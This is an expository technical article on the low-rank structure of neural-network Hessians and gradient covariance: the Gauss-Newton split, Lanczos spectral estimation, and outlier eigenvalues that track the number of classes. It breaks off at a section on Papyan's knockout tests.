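# Low-rank structure in the Hessian and gradient covariance of neural networks during training

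## The Hessian, the gradient covariance and how their eigenvalues are measured

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its parameters, and it describes how the loss curves around their current values. In trained classifiers, the loss usually curves steeply along a few directions and is almost flat along nearly all the others. The number of steep directions tends to be close to the number of classes the network distinguishes, and the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, often lies mostly along them. The covariance of the gradients of individual training examples is similarly dominated by a few directions. These observations led some researchers to claim that training happens in a tiny subspace of the parameter space. Whether the observations support this claim depends largely on what researchers measured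 and how.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A classification network with P parameters, collected in a vector θ, maps an input x to C scores f(θ, x), one per class. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The training loss L(θ) is the average of this loss over the n training examples.

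The gradient g is the vector of the P first derivatives of L, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, updating θ to θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes the same update with a gradient averaged over a small random batch of examples, which takes less computation but is noisier.

The Hessian H is the P × P table of second derivatives. For a small displacement d,

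L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

An eigenvector of H is a direction u that H only scales, so Hu = λu, where the scale factor λ is the eigenvalue. If u has length one, λ is the second derivative of the loss along u. Because H is symmetric, it has P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

The two-parameter loss L(a, b) = 50a² + ½b² shows how Hessian eigenvalues affect gradient descent. Its Hessian has eigenvalue 100 along a and 1 along b, so the surface is a long valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Each step with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, while b takes 69 steps to halve. With η above 0.02, a overshoots zero by more each step and the run diverges. In general, the limit on η is 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the largest Hessian eigenvalue.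 Real training often stays near this limit, a regime called the edge of stability.

### The Hessian in two pieces

The loss is a function of the logits, and the logits are a function of the parameters. Differentiating twice with the chain rule therefore gives two terms, H = G + R:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Sᵢ Jᵢ, with Sᵢ = diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ

R = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic) ∇²f_c(θ, xᵢ)

Here Jᵢ is the C × P matrix of first derivatives of the logits on example i, pᵢ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and yᵢ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which would be the whole Hessian if the network were linear in its parameters. R collects the curvature of the network's outputs, weighted by the prediction error. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) uses this split to study which term causes which feature of the spectrum.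 With squared loss the formulas have the same form, except that Sᵢ becomes the identity and the error is output minus target.

G has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature in H must come from R. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference between H and G by a quantity that grows with the total prediction error, so the two are equal when the network fits the data perfectly. For squared loss, this is a strong reason to expect G to dominate late in training. It is a weaker reason for cross-entropy, because G can shrink along with R. In a two-class problem, if the network gives the correct class probability 1 − ε, the error has size ε and the entries of Sᵢ have size ε(1 − ε). Which term is larger in a given classifier therefore has to be measured.

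(The split also depends on where one cuts the composition. Kunstner and colleagues point out that a perverse cut makes G equal to the whole Hessian. The convention for classifiers, and the one in the formulas above, is to cut at the logits.)

### Three matrices built from gradients

With label y, the gradient on example i is Jᵢᵀ(pᵢ − y). If y is sampled from the model's probabilities pᵢ instead of taken from the dataset, (pᵢ − y)(pᵢ − y)ᵀ averages to exactly Sᵢ, so the average outer product of the gradients is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. This average is also the Fisher information matrix, so the two matrices are equal under cross-entropy loss. Computing the average with the dataset's labels generally gives a different matrix.

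| Matrix | Labels | Mean gradient | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix, F | drawn from the model's predictions | zero on every example | equals G for cross-entropy |
| Gradient second moment, M (often "empirical Fisher") | true labels | kept | (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ |
| Gradient covariance | true labels | subtracted | M − ggᵀ |

The name "empirical Fisher" is ambiguous. Statisticians often use it for F, because F already relies on a sample of inputs, while machine-learning papers use it for M. Kunstner and colleagues suggest calling M the gradient's non-central second moment, and the shorter name "gradient second moment" also avoids the ambiguity.

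M and the covariance differ by the rank-one matrix ggᵀ, which is zero wherever the full gradient g is zero. Elsewhere, subtracting ggᵀ from M can remove at most one large eigenvalue, which matters when comparing a paper that counts C large eigenvalues with one that counts C − 1.

M and F converge at the minimum of the loss if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to find it. Under those conditions, both also approach the Hessian. Large networks don't meet the second condition. They can fit nearly every training example, at which point the individual gradients go to zero, and so does M. In the two-class example above, M shrinks like ε² while G shrinks like ε. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that M is close to F. Kunstner and colleagues built logistic regression problems in which M approximated F badly at the minimum, yet the models there classified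 at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% in the problem where M worked. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, had already called M considerably less useful as a curvature matrix.

The leading eigenvectors of the Hessian H and the gradient covariance can agree even when the two matrices differ in scale. The usual measure of agreement between two k-dimensional subspaces with orthonormal bases U and V is the overlap (1/k)‖UᵀV‖², where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and about k/P for random ones. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2026) measured it between the Hessian and the gradient covariance in small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), both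 with ten classes. The overlap was near-perfect for the leading nine directions. So in small classifiers, the gradient covariance seems to be a fair guide to which directions of H have high curvature, though not to how large that curvature is.

### Multiplying by a matrix too large to store

One of Papyan's image classifiers has 28 million parameters, so its Hessian H has 784 trillion entries. These would take up about three petabytes in single precision, which is too large to diagonalise in practice. Researchers can still study its eigenvalues because they can compute the product Hv, for any chosen vector v, without storing H. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters θ move along v. Software can therefore compute the gradient, take its dot product with v, and differentiate the result with respect to θ. This method is called the Pearlmutter trick, and according to *Neumann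 Optimizer* (2017) it takes only slightly more computation than a gradient.

A cruder route takes two ordinary gradients at nearby points and subtracts:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this version on language models of up to 100 billion parameters because it works with the software that spreads such models over many processors. The step ε must be small enough that the curvature changes little along it, but large enough that rounding error doesn't dominate. In 32-bit arithmetic, they estimate that the best step is roughly 0.001 to 0.01, with a typical error near 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common for large models, the best step is around 0.1 and the error around 10⁻². The formula returns the average of Hv over the segment from θ − εv to θ + εv, so the larger step used in bfloat16 slightly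 smooths the measured Hessian.

### From products to eigenvalues: the Lanczos method

The power method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian H, which turns the vector towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. It keeps only the last vector, while the Lanczos method keeps the information from all the intermediate products.

1. Draw a random vector q₁ of length one.
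2. At step j, compute Hq_j. Record α_j = q_j·Hq_j, the curvature along q_j.
3. Subtract from Hq_j its components along q_j and q_(j−1). Record the length β_j of what is left, and rescale it to length one to get q_(j+1).
4. After m steps, write the α's on the diagonal of an m × m matrix T and the β's just above and below it. Find the eigenvalues of T, which takes next to no time.

The eigenvalues of T, known as Ritz values, are the estimates of eigenvalues of H. Step 3 as a formula is the three-term recurrence

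β_j q_(j+1) = Hq_j − α_j q_j − β_(j−1) q_(j−1).

Subtracting two components is enough to make the new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones because H is symmetric. The component of Hq_j along any older vector qᵢ (i < j − 1) equals the component of q_j along Hqᵢ. This is zero because Hqᵢ is a combination of q₁ through q_(i+1), and q_j is already perpendicular to those. Chen (2024) puts the same fact in matrix form in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, where T must be symmetric and has zeros below its first subdiagonal, so it also has zeros above its first superdiagonal.

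Stochastic Lanczos quadrature turns this into an estimate of the whole eigenvalue distribution. A random starting vector has an average squared component of 1/P along each eigenvector of H. The method weights each Ritz value by the square of the first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of T. The m weighted Ritz values then reproduce the average of every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 over the true eigenvalues, where each eigenvalue is weighted by the starting vector's squared component along its eigenvector. This is Gaussian quadrature, and in general no m-point rule is exact to a higher degree. In the crowded part of the spectrum, one Ritz value represents a large block of eigenvalues, and its weight estimates the share of the spectrum in that block. Replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian and averaging over a few random starts gives a smooth curve.

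Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a digit classifier with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute the eigenvalues exactly. With 90 steps and ten random starts, the total area between the estimated and exact density curves was about 0.0012, where the area under each curve is one. That agreement is very good, but both curves were smoothed with bumps about 0.003 wide. The test therefore validates the location of the large eigenvalues and the broad outline of the rest, but gives little evidence about structure finer than the bumps. Hessian products take up almost all the computing time. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs, one random start took about half as long as training the network.

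### What m steps can and cannot resolve

After m steps, every vector Lanczos has built is a polynomial in H of degree less than m, applied to q₁. Such a vector approximates a single eigenvector only if the polynomial is large at that eigenvector's eigenvalue and small at all the others.

A low-degree polynomial can single out an eigenvalue that lies outside the bulk of the spectrum. If the bulk is rescaled to the interval from −1 to 1, the Chebyshev polynomials stay within ±1 on it and grow faster outside it than any other polynomials of the same degree with that bound. At 1.1, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 20 is already about 3,600, and that of degree 30 about 300,000. A random starting vector in 28 million dimensions has a component of only about 1/5,300 along any one eigenvector, but a few dozen steps amplify that component enough to detect an isolated eigenvalue. To single out an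 eigenvalue inside the bulk, the polynomial would have to be large there and small at eigenvalues very close by, which a low degree doesn't allow. A short run therefore resolves the extreme eigenvalues but gives only a blurred picture of the rest. In *Neumann Optimizer*, ten steps per measurement were enough to follow the most positive and most negative eigenvalues through training.

The same polynomials also indicate the resolution. Chen shows that at a distance of 1/(2m²) past the edge, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree m is still below 2. So near the end of an interval, a polynomial of degree m cannot distinguish points much closer together than the interval's width divided by m². For a matrix like G, whose eigenvalues run from zero to λ₁, this motivates a rule of thumb in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) that m Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues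 down to about λ₁/m². Ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to 1/100 of the largest, and 90 steps down to 1/8,100. Meterez, Nair and colleagues ran 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million non-embedding parameters, which gives a ratio of about 1.4 million between the largest eigenvalue and the smallest resolvable one. The full Hessian is harder because Lanczos must also resolve large negative eigenvalues before it reaches the small ones. They say this roughly halves the effective m, which would cut the ratio by a factor of four.

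This rule of thumb is a heuristic. Proven bounds on how far the estimated distribution of eigenvalues can lie from the true one came only in the early 2020s, decades after the methods themselves, and the first were much weaker than the rule of thumb. They bounded the average error by a fraction of the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 100 and the bulk lies below 0.01, an error of 1% of the largest is a hundred times bigger than anything in the bulk. Bhattacharjee, Jayaram and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Spectral Density Estimation via Explicit and Implicit Deflation*, proved a guarantee much closer to the rule of thumb. They showed that stochastic Lanczos quadrature in effect removes the largest eigenvalues by itself, so the main part of the error scales with the next largest. This takes extra steps, roughly in proportion to the number of large eigenvalues, and more if some of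 them nearly coincide. A spectrum with ten outliers and a small bulk is close to the ideal case for this guarantee.

Rounding error also affects Lanczos. The vectors q_j gradually stop being perpendicular, and the method finds the same eigenvalue again. In an example of Chen's, the true top eigenvalues are 1000, 588 and 346, but the computed list begins 1000, 1000, 1000, 588, 588. These repeats, called "ghosts", could badly distort a count of large eigenvalues that is to be compared with the number of classes. Storing every q_j and repeatedly re-orthogonalising against all of them prevents this. Meterez and colleagues found that accuracy degraded around step 100 without re-orthogonalisation, and their stored vectors filled about 750 gigabytes across 16 graphics processors. Papyan accepted ghosts to avoid storing the vectors, and found that the overall density was still accurate on synthetic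 matrices. For the outliers he could use subspace iteration, a separate method that repeatedly multiplies C vectors at once and keeps them perpendicular.

### Three things "low-rank" can mean

**Exactly zero eigenvalues.** A matrix with many of these is low-rank in the textbook sense. Each Sᵢ has rank at most C − 1, so G has rank at most n(C − 1). With 50,000 training images and ten classes, this bound is 450,000, so more than 98% of the eigenvalues of G are exactly zero in a network with 28 million parameters. The bound depends only on the number of images and classes, so it also holds for random labels or an untrained network. It does not apply to R.

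In most claims about neural networks, "low-rank" means that there is a gap after the first few eigenvalues. Papyan informally defines outliers as eigenvalues that each stand isolated from the rest, and the bulk as a collection whose histogram looks continuous. A gap doesn't imply that the bulk is negligible. If ten eigenvalues equal 10 and a million equal 0.001, the ten account for 99.9% of the sum of squares but only 9% of the plain sum. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a non-trivial part of the Hessian's total is in the tiny eigenvalues of the bulk.

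The eigenvalues may decay quickly but smoothly, with no gap between the large and small ones, for instance as a power law in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α. Meterez and colleagues fitted α ≈ 0.96 to the tail of G in their language model and about 0.65 to the tail of H. With α = 1 and 100 million eigenvalues, the first ten hold 15% of the total and the first thousand hold 39%. Without a gap, the "top subspace" has no natural dimension, and the analyst has to choose a cutoff.

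### Two ways to state alignment

Let u₁ to u_k be the leading eigenvectors of H, and let Πg be the projection of the gradient onto their span, the top subspace. Papers report the alignment of the gradient with that subspace in one of two ways:

- by length, ‖Πg‖ / ‖g‖
- by squared length, ‖Πg‖² / ‖g‖² = Σ (uᵢ·g)² / ‖g‖², summed over the first k eigenvectors

The share of the gradient's squared length in the top subspace is the square of the share of its length, so an alignment of 0.9 by length is 0.81 by squared length, and 0.5 is only 0.25. The squared shares in the top and bulk subspaces add up to one, but the shares of length do not, and a gradient with 0.9 of its length in the top subspace still has 0.44 in the bulk. For a random direction the squared share averages k/P, which is less than one in a million for ten directions out of 28 million, so even a modest alignment is far from chance.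 The alignment also depends on whether g is the full gradient or that of a single batch. Lanczos can measure the squared version if it starts from the gradient instead of a random vector, because the weights on the Ritz values then estimate the gradient's squared shares.

Neither number measures the share of the excess loss (the loss above the minimum) that lies in the top subspace. On a quadratic surface with positive curvature, the excess loss along uᵢ is (uᵢ·g)²/(2λᵢ), so a steep direction contributes more to the squared gradient than a flat direction with the same excess loss. In the two-parameter valley, the gradient at a = 0.1, b = 1 is (10, 1). Its alignment with the steep direction is 0.995 by length and 0.990 by squared length, but half of the excess loss lies along the flat direction.

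## A few large eigenvalues and a mass of small ones in image classifiers

Neural-network researchers were studying Hessian eigenvalues by the early 1990s, mainly to choose learning rates. LeCun, Kanter and Solla (1991) worked out the spectrum of a single linear layer and used it to find the best learning rate, as Yao, Gholami and colleagues recount in *PyHessian* (2019). Papyan credits a later tutorial by LeCun and colleagues, *Efficient BackProp* (1998), with one of the first histograms to show a bulk and a few large outliers. Researchers linked the number of outliers to the number of classes almost two decades later.

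### Exact counts in small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, used networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue. In the simplest case, the data were two clusters of points in the plane, and the networks had between 18 and 434 parameters. After training, two eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest. Extra parameters only added eigenvalues at or near zero, and the results were similar for squared loss and cross-entropy. Widening the clusters until they overlapped increased the top two eigenvalues by more than they had varied across 5,000 random initialisations. Sagun and colleagues concluded that the few large eigenvalues depend on the data, while the mass of small ones depends on the architecture.

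Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, then varied the number of clusters from 2 to 50, in networks of 4,022 to 5,510 parameters. The main text gives an exact match between the number of clusters and the number of eigenvalues above a visible gap. The appendix is less tidy. It counts outliers by three rules: cut at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, cut at the largest ratio between neighbours, or look for the elbow in the plot. These are the counts for one group of networks, trained with SGD:

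| Clusters | Largest gap | Largest ratio | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

This is the worst of three groups that used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Over all 15 ReLU networks, the elbow rule came within one of the number of clusters 13 times, the gap rule 11 times and the ratio rule 7 times. In networks with tanh units (a smooth S-shaped function), neither automatic rule came close for 5, 10 or 20 clusters. The gap rule often fails because the outliers differ so much in size that the largest gap lies between two of them. The elbow rule does best, but it relies on judgement, and the person judging knew which number to expect. These results suggest that there are about as many outliers as classes, but they don't show whether the number is C or C − 1.

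Papyan (2020) describes a pattern that suggests why the number of large eigenvalues is ambiguous. With C classes, one eigenvalue lies far beyond all the others, C − 1 more form a second group, and another C(C − 1) sit just above the main bulk, sometimes as separate spikes and sometimes merged into a "mini-bulk". For ten classes, the groups have 1, 9 and 90 members, so an analyst could count 9, 10 or nearly 100 large eigenvalues, depending on which groups they include.

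Sagun, Evci and colleagues also tested the effect of width, using 1,000 MNIST digits and networks with one hidden layer of 10, 30, 50 or 70 units. The upper end of the spectrum kept its shape as the network grew. Every network still had some negative eigenvalues after training, which made up a roughly constant share of the spectrum and were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers.

### Networks with millions of parameters

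Patterns found in networks this small might not persist in practical ones. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) trained two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. VGG11 is a plain stack of layers with 28 million parameters, and ResNet18 has skip connections that add a block's input to its output. He used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. He trained on 20 sample sizes, from 10 to 5,000 images per class, and chose each learning rate from 100 candidates by test error.

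The VGG11 spectra had a bulk and outliers on all the datasets, for both training and test images. Papyan writes that the number of outliers is "arguably" the number of classes, C. He is right to hedge, because his method extracts the top C eigenvalues before estimating the rest, so C eigenvalues stand out in his plots whatever the spectrum looks like. When he ran the Lanczos method on a ResNet18 without this step, the outliers appeared in the same places. The large eigenvalues are therefore not an artefact of the extraction, though the count still depends on visual judgement.

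Papyan also computed the spectra of the two pieces of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix G and the remainder R. The outliers appeared in G at about the same positions as in the full Hessian, and R had none. When the Hessian was computed on the training images, most of the bulk came from R. In the case he examined most closely, the eigenvalues of R were spread almost symmetrically around zero, with tails that fell off as a power law.

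This result corrects an argument in the 2017 paper by Sagun, Evci and colleagues, who expected R to be negligible late in training because the prediction errors that weight it should be uncorrelated with the curvature of the outputs. Papyan found that R was never negligible and was sometimes the larger piece. G is therefore a usable substitute for the Hessian for studying the outliers but a poor one for studying the bulk.

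### How the spectrum changes during training

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked full eigenvalue spectra while training a ResNet-32 (460,000 parameters) and a VGG-11 (over 10 million) on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 (over 11 million) on ImageNet. At initialisation, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum. In the ResNet-32, they were gone after 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. The overall shape of the spectrum was stable from then on, with more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues close to zero.

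The amount of negative curvature left at the end of training seems to depend on how well the network fits its data. On CIFAR-10, the sum of the squared positive eigenvalues was about seven times that of the squared negative ones. On ImageNet it was only 1.4 times as large, and the unsquared sums were within 4% of each other in magnitude. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the negative eigenvalues in earlier work were tiny because networks could fit those datasets perfectly. This is plausible because R, the only source of negative curvature, depends on prediction errors, which stay large on ImageNet.

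The outliers grow and then shrink during training. In Papyan's VGG11 on CIFAR-10, G grew until about when the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible compared with R. This shrinking is expected under cross-entropy once a network becomes confident. A spectrum from the end of a very long run can therefore have much smaller outliers than one from the middle.

Anything that keeps the network from becoming very confident in its predictions should keep the outlier eigenvalues large. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has this effect. In a softmax classifier with 7,850 parameters on MNIST, the top eigenvalue rose from 12.3 without weight decay to 15.8 at the strongest setting. In a wide residual network with 36.5 million parameters on CIFAR-100, the top eigenvalue was almost 30 times larger with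 weight decay than without it, even though both versions fitted more than 99.99% of the training images.

The measured spectrum also depends on how many images are used to compute the Hessian. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) compares the Hessian over all the training data with the Hessian over a batch of 128 images, at the same weights of a 110-layer residual network, and finds that the batch spectrum is much broader at every stage of training. A spectrum from a small subsample can therefore exaggerate the spread of the eigenvalues for the full training loss.

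Two studies on CIFAR-10 disagree about how skip connections affect the eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues removed the connections from a ResNet-32 and found that all the eigenvalues moved towards zero. Yao and colleagues removed them from residual networks of four depths, including 32 layers, and found that the sum of the eigenvalues rose at every depth. The evidence from Yao and colleagues is stronger because they followed the networks through training and chose the best learning rate for each, while Ghorbani and colleagues compared one pair of networks at a single step.

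### Learning rate and batch size

*The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak et al., 2020) proposes a simple account of how the learning rate η limits the outlier eigenvalues. Early in training, the sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) rises until SGD becomes unstable along the steepest direction, at what the paper calls the break-even point. After that, SGD can't stay in steeper regions because the instability pushes it back out. With full-batch gradients, the break-even point comes when the sharpness reaches 2/η. Small batches add noise, which makes it come earlier.

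They tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The sharpness peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a learning rate of 0.01. These peaks are slightly above the full-batch limits of 20 and 200, perhaps because the Hessian estimates used about 5% of the training images. Both the sharpness and the top eigenvalue of the gradient covariance peaked early, at around 60% training accuracy.

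The gradient covariance changed in the same direction as the Hessian:

- Its largest eigenvalue peaked at 0.68 with the higher learning rate and 3.30 with the lower one.
- Its spectrum also had more outliers at the lower learning rate.
- Its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, peaked at 5.6 in training with batches of 10 and at 10.9 with batches of 100.

Small batches give noisier gradients, but the authors measured both networks with batches of 128, so the batch-size result reflects where training had led the parameters. The 2017 experiments by Sagun, Evci and colleagues are consistent with this. At a fixed learning rate, batches of 512 led to larger outliers than batches of 10, but not more of them.

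These covariance measurements describe only the top of the spectrum. In most experiments, Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated the matrix from 25 batch gradients, so the estimate has at most 24 non-zero eigenvalues, while the true covariance can have nearly as many as there are training examples. They measure how evenly the gradients vary by the ratio of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue to the largest, which reached 0.37 at the higher learning rate and 0.24 at the lower. Both ratios would be far smaller if the estimate included the bulk of small eigenvalues.

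Ghorbani and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, almost 99% of the total gradient second moment lay in its top few directions. These directions had an overlap of about 99% with those of the Hessian's outlier eigenvalues.

When they cut the learning rate partway through training, the large Hessian eigenvalues shrank. This result can be reconciled with the break-even account, although a lower learning rate should allow steeper curvature. The account concerns the learning rate early in training, and it sets a ceiling on the sharpness without requiring the sharpness to stay there. A late cut raises the ceiling, but it also lets the loss fall, which tends to shrink G.

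### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the inputs to each unit so that they have mean zero and variance one over the current batch. Ghorbani and colleagues added it to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it. They measured outliers by the ratio of the largest Hessian eigenvalue to the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. Throughout training, this ratio was much higher in the ResNet-32 without batch normalisation than with it, and the spectra of the VGG-11 and the ImageNet network differed in the same way. The gradient also lay mostly along the leading directions without batch normalisation, but much less so with it. They concluded that batch normalisation pushes the outliers back into the bulk, and that this is why it speeds up training.

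*Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) extends the finding to other normalisation methods. In a wide residual network without skip connections, most of these methods lowered the same kind of ratio. The exception was layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance over the units of a layer for a single example.

Yet Papyan also used batch normalisation in his VGG11, in place of dropout (the random silencing of units), and the network's spectra had about C clear outliers. Several differences between the two studies could explain the discrepancy.

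Ghorbani and colleagues used the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the K-th because they assumed there are K − 1 outliers, which would put the K-th eigenvalue in the bulk. If there are K outliers, as Papyan's pattern implies, the ratio compares the largest outlier with the smallest and does not measure the gap between the outliers and the bulk. With K = 10, ten eigenvalues of 10 above a bulk at 0.001 would give a ratio of 1, the same as if there were no outliers. A drop in the ratio may therefore mean only that the largest outliers have moved closer to the others.

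Jastrzębski and colleagues trained their small network with batch normalisation at learning rates from 0.001 to 1. At 0.001, the top eigenvalue of the gradient covariance peaked at 12, compared with 3.3 for the network trained without batch normalisation at a learning rate of 0.01. They argue that batch normalisation improves the spectrum only when combined with a high learning rate, and that it makes high rates possible. At a rate of 1, the network without it diverged.

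The most direct test of the claim that batch normalisation suppresses outlier eigenvalues comes from Ghorbani and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-32 using means and variances from the whole dataset instead of the current batch. As they had predicted, strong outliers returned and training became much slower. But they also note that this version needs a learning rate 100 times lower. If only this version was trained at the lower rate, the rate itself could account for some of the returning outliers.

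A network with batch normalisation uses batch statistics in training mode and fixed running averages in evaluation mode, so it computes a different function, with a different Hessian, in each mode. Granziol compared wide residual networks trained with and without weight decay. The one with weight decay was almost 30 times sharper in training mode and nearly 1,000 times sharper in evaluation mode. He points out that earlier Hessian studies ignored this choice of mode. Ghorbani and colleagues define their loss batch by batch, which corresponds to training mode, but Papyan doesn't specify a mode.

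Yao and colleagues disagree with the usual account for another reason. They measured the absolute size of the eigenvalues and found that the effect of batch normalisation depended on depth. In a 20-layer residual network, the top eigenvalue was about 150 with batch normalisation and 100 without it. In a 32-layer network, removing batch normalisation raised the sum of the eigenvalues from about 2,000 to 10,000. But it also lowered accuracy from 92% to 67%, so this comparison is partly between a well-trained network and a poorly trained one.

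The absolute size of the eigenvalues is also a doubtful measure here, because doubling the weights that feed into a batch-normalised layer leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to those weights and quarters their curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used a ratio.

Batch normalisation at ordinary learning rates probably shrinks the largest outlier eigenvalues relative to the rest, but there is only weak evidence that it removes all the outliers.

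### What the eigenvalues leave open

Matching the number of outliers to the number of classes doesn't identify their cause. In the 2017 cluster experiments, each added cluster also brought a new label and a new output unit, so the number of outliers could have depended on any of the three. The outliers appear in G, which narrows the search, but G combines the number of labels, the network's predictions and the derivatives of its outputs. To find the cause, one has to remove a candidate component from the matrix and see whether the outliers disappear.

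The eigenvalues alone don't determine how much each direction matters for learning, because the excess loss also depends on the distance to the minimum along each direction. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the total absolute curvature. If all the eigenvalues were positive and the parameters were equally far from the minimum in every direction, almost half of the excess loss would lie in those nearly flat directions.

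## Why the number of large eigenvalues follows the number of classes

The outliers in the Hessian come from the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is the average of JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ over the training examples. The number of classes C enters this formula through Sᵢ, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. But the softmax limits only the rank of each example's term. The average over thousands of examples has about C large eigenvalues only if examples of the same class also have similar gradients.

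### What the softmax contributes

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. The matrix Sᵢ = diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ therefore has rank at most C − 1, and each example adds at most C − 1 directions of curvature to G. Different examples can add different directions, so the rank of the average G depends on how much the logit gradients (the rows of Jᵢ) vary between examples.

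| Logit gradients | Largest possible rank of G | With 10 classes and 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| the same for every example | C − 1 | 9 |
| the same within each class | C(C − 1) | 90 |
| different for every example | n(C − 1) | 450,000 |

If the logit gradients are the same within each class, the 90 directions still differ in steepness. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 − ε and splits the rest evenly among the wrong classes. Then Sᵢ has one eigenvalue of ε(1 − ε)C/(C − 1), for raising the correct logit relative to all the others, and C − 2 eigenvalues of ε/(C − 1), for changes among the wrong logits. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the first eigenvalue is nine times as large as each of the others. If the logit gradients of different classes are similar in length and not too correlated, each class gives G one steep direction and C − 2 shallower ones, so G has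 C steep directions in total.

### Splitting G by class

Real gradients vary within a class. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, therefore separated the average gradients from the variation around them. G is the average outer product of gradients whose labels are sampled from the model's own predictions. Summing over every possible label c′ instead of sampling one gives

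G = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c′ p_ic′ g_ic′ g_ic′ᵀ, with g_ic′ = Jᵢᵀ(pᵢ − y_c′),

where y_c′ is the label vector for class c′. The vector g_ic′ is the gradient that example i would have if its label were c′, and Papyan later named it the extended gradient. In CIFAR-10, a photograph of a cat has one extended gradient for its true label and nine for the labels it might have had.

Papyan's 2020 paper averages these vectors in steps, weighting each by the predicted probability of its label:

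1. Averaging over the examples of class c, with the would-be label c′ held fixed, gives a cross-class mean.
2. Averaging the cross-class means of class c over all the wrong labels gives a class mean.
3. Averaging the class means gives the global mean.

G is then the sum of four matrices. The first is the second moment of the class means. The second is the spread of the cross-class means around their class means, and the third is the spread of individual extended gradients around their cross-class means. The fourth comes from the average gradients with correct labels, which are close to zero by the end of training.

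Papyan attributed each group of eigenvalues he had seen to one of these pieces. In his account, the global mean causes the single largest outlier, and the differences between class means cause the next C − 1. The cross-class means cause a small group of about C(C − 1), and the variation within classes causes the bulk.

Papyan's class means use only wrong labels, but they are closely related to the ordinary gradients. For any one example, the extended gradients weighted by their probabilities add up to zero, because the labels average to pᵢ under the same weights. The wrong-label part is therefore the exact opposite of the correct-label part, so each class mean points directly away from the average gradient of its class, if that average gives more weight to confident examples. The ordinary class-mean gradients thus span nearly the same subspace, and one can compute them without a Lanczos run.

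The same cancellation reduces the number of cross-class directions. Each class has C cross-class means, but only C − 1 are independent, and the class mean accounts for one of those. That leaves C − 2 per class, so with ten classes the small group has at most 80 members. Papyan gives the number as C(C − 1), or 90, in his general description, but in his plots of measured spectra he assigns C² − 2C, or 80, eigenvalues to this group.

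### Removing one piece at a time

Papyan tested these attributions with what he calls knockouts. He removed one piece from the matrix, by subtracting it or projecting out the directions it spans, and recomputed the spectrum. If a group of eigenvalues disappeared, he attributed the group to that piece.

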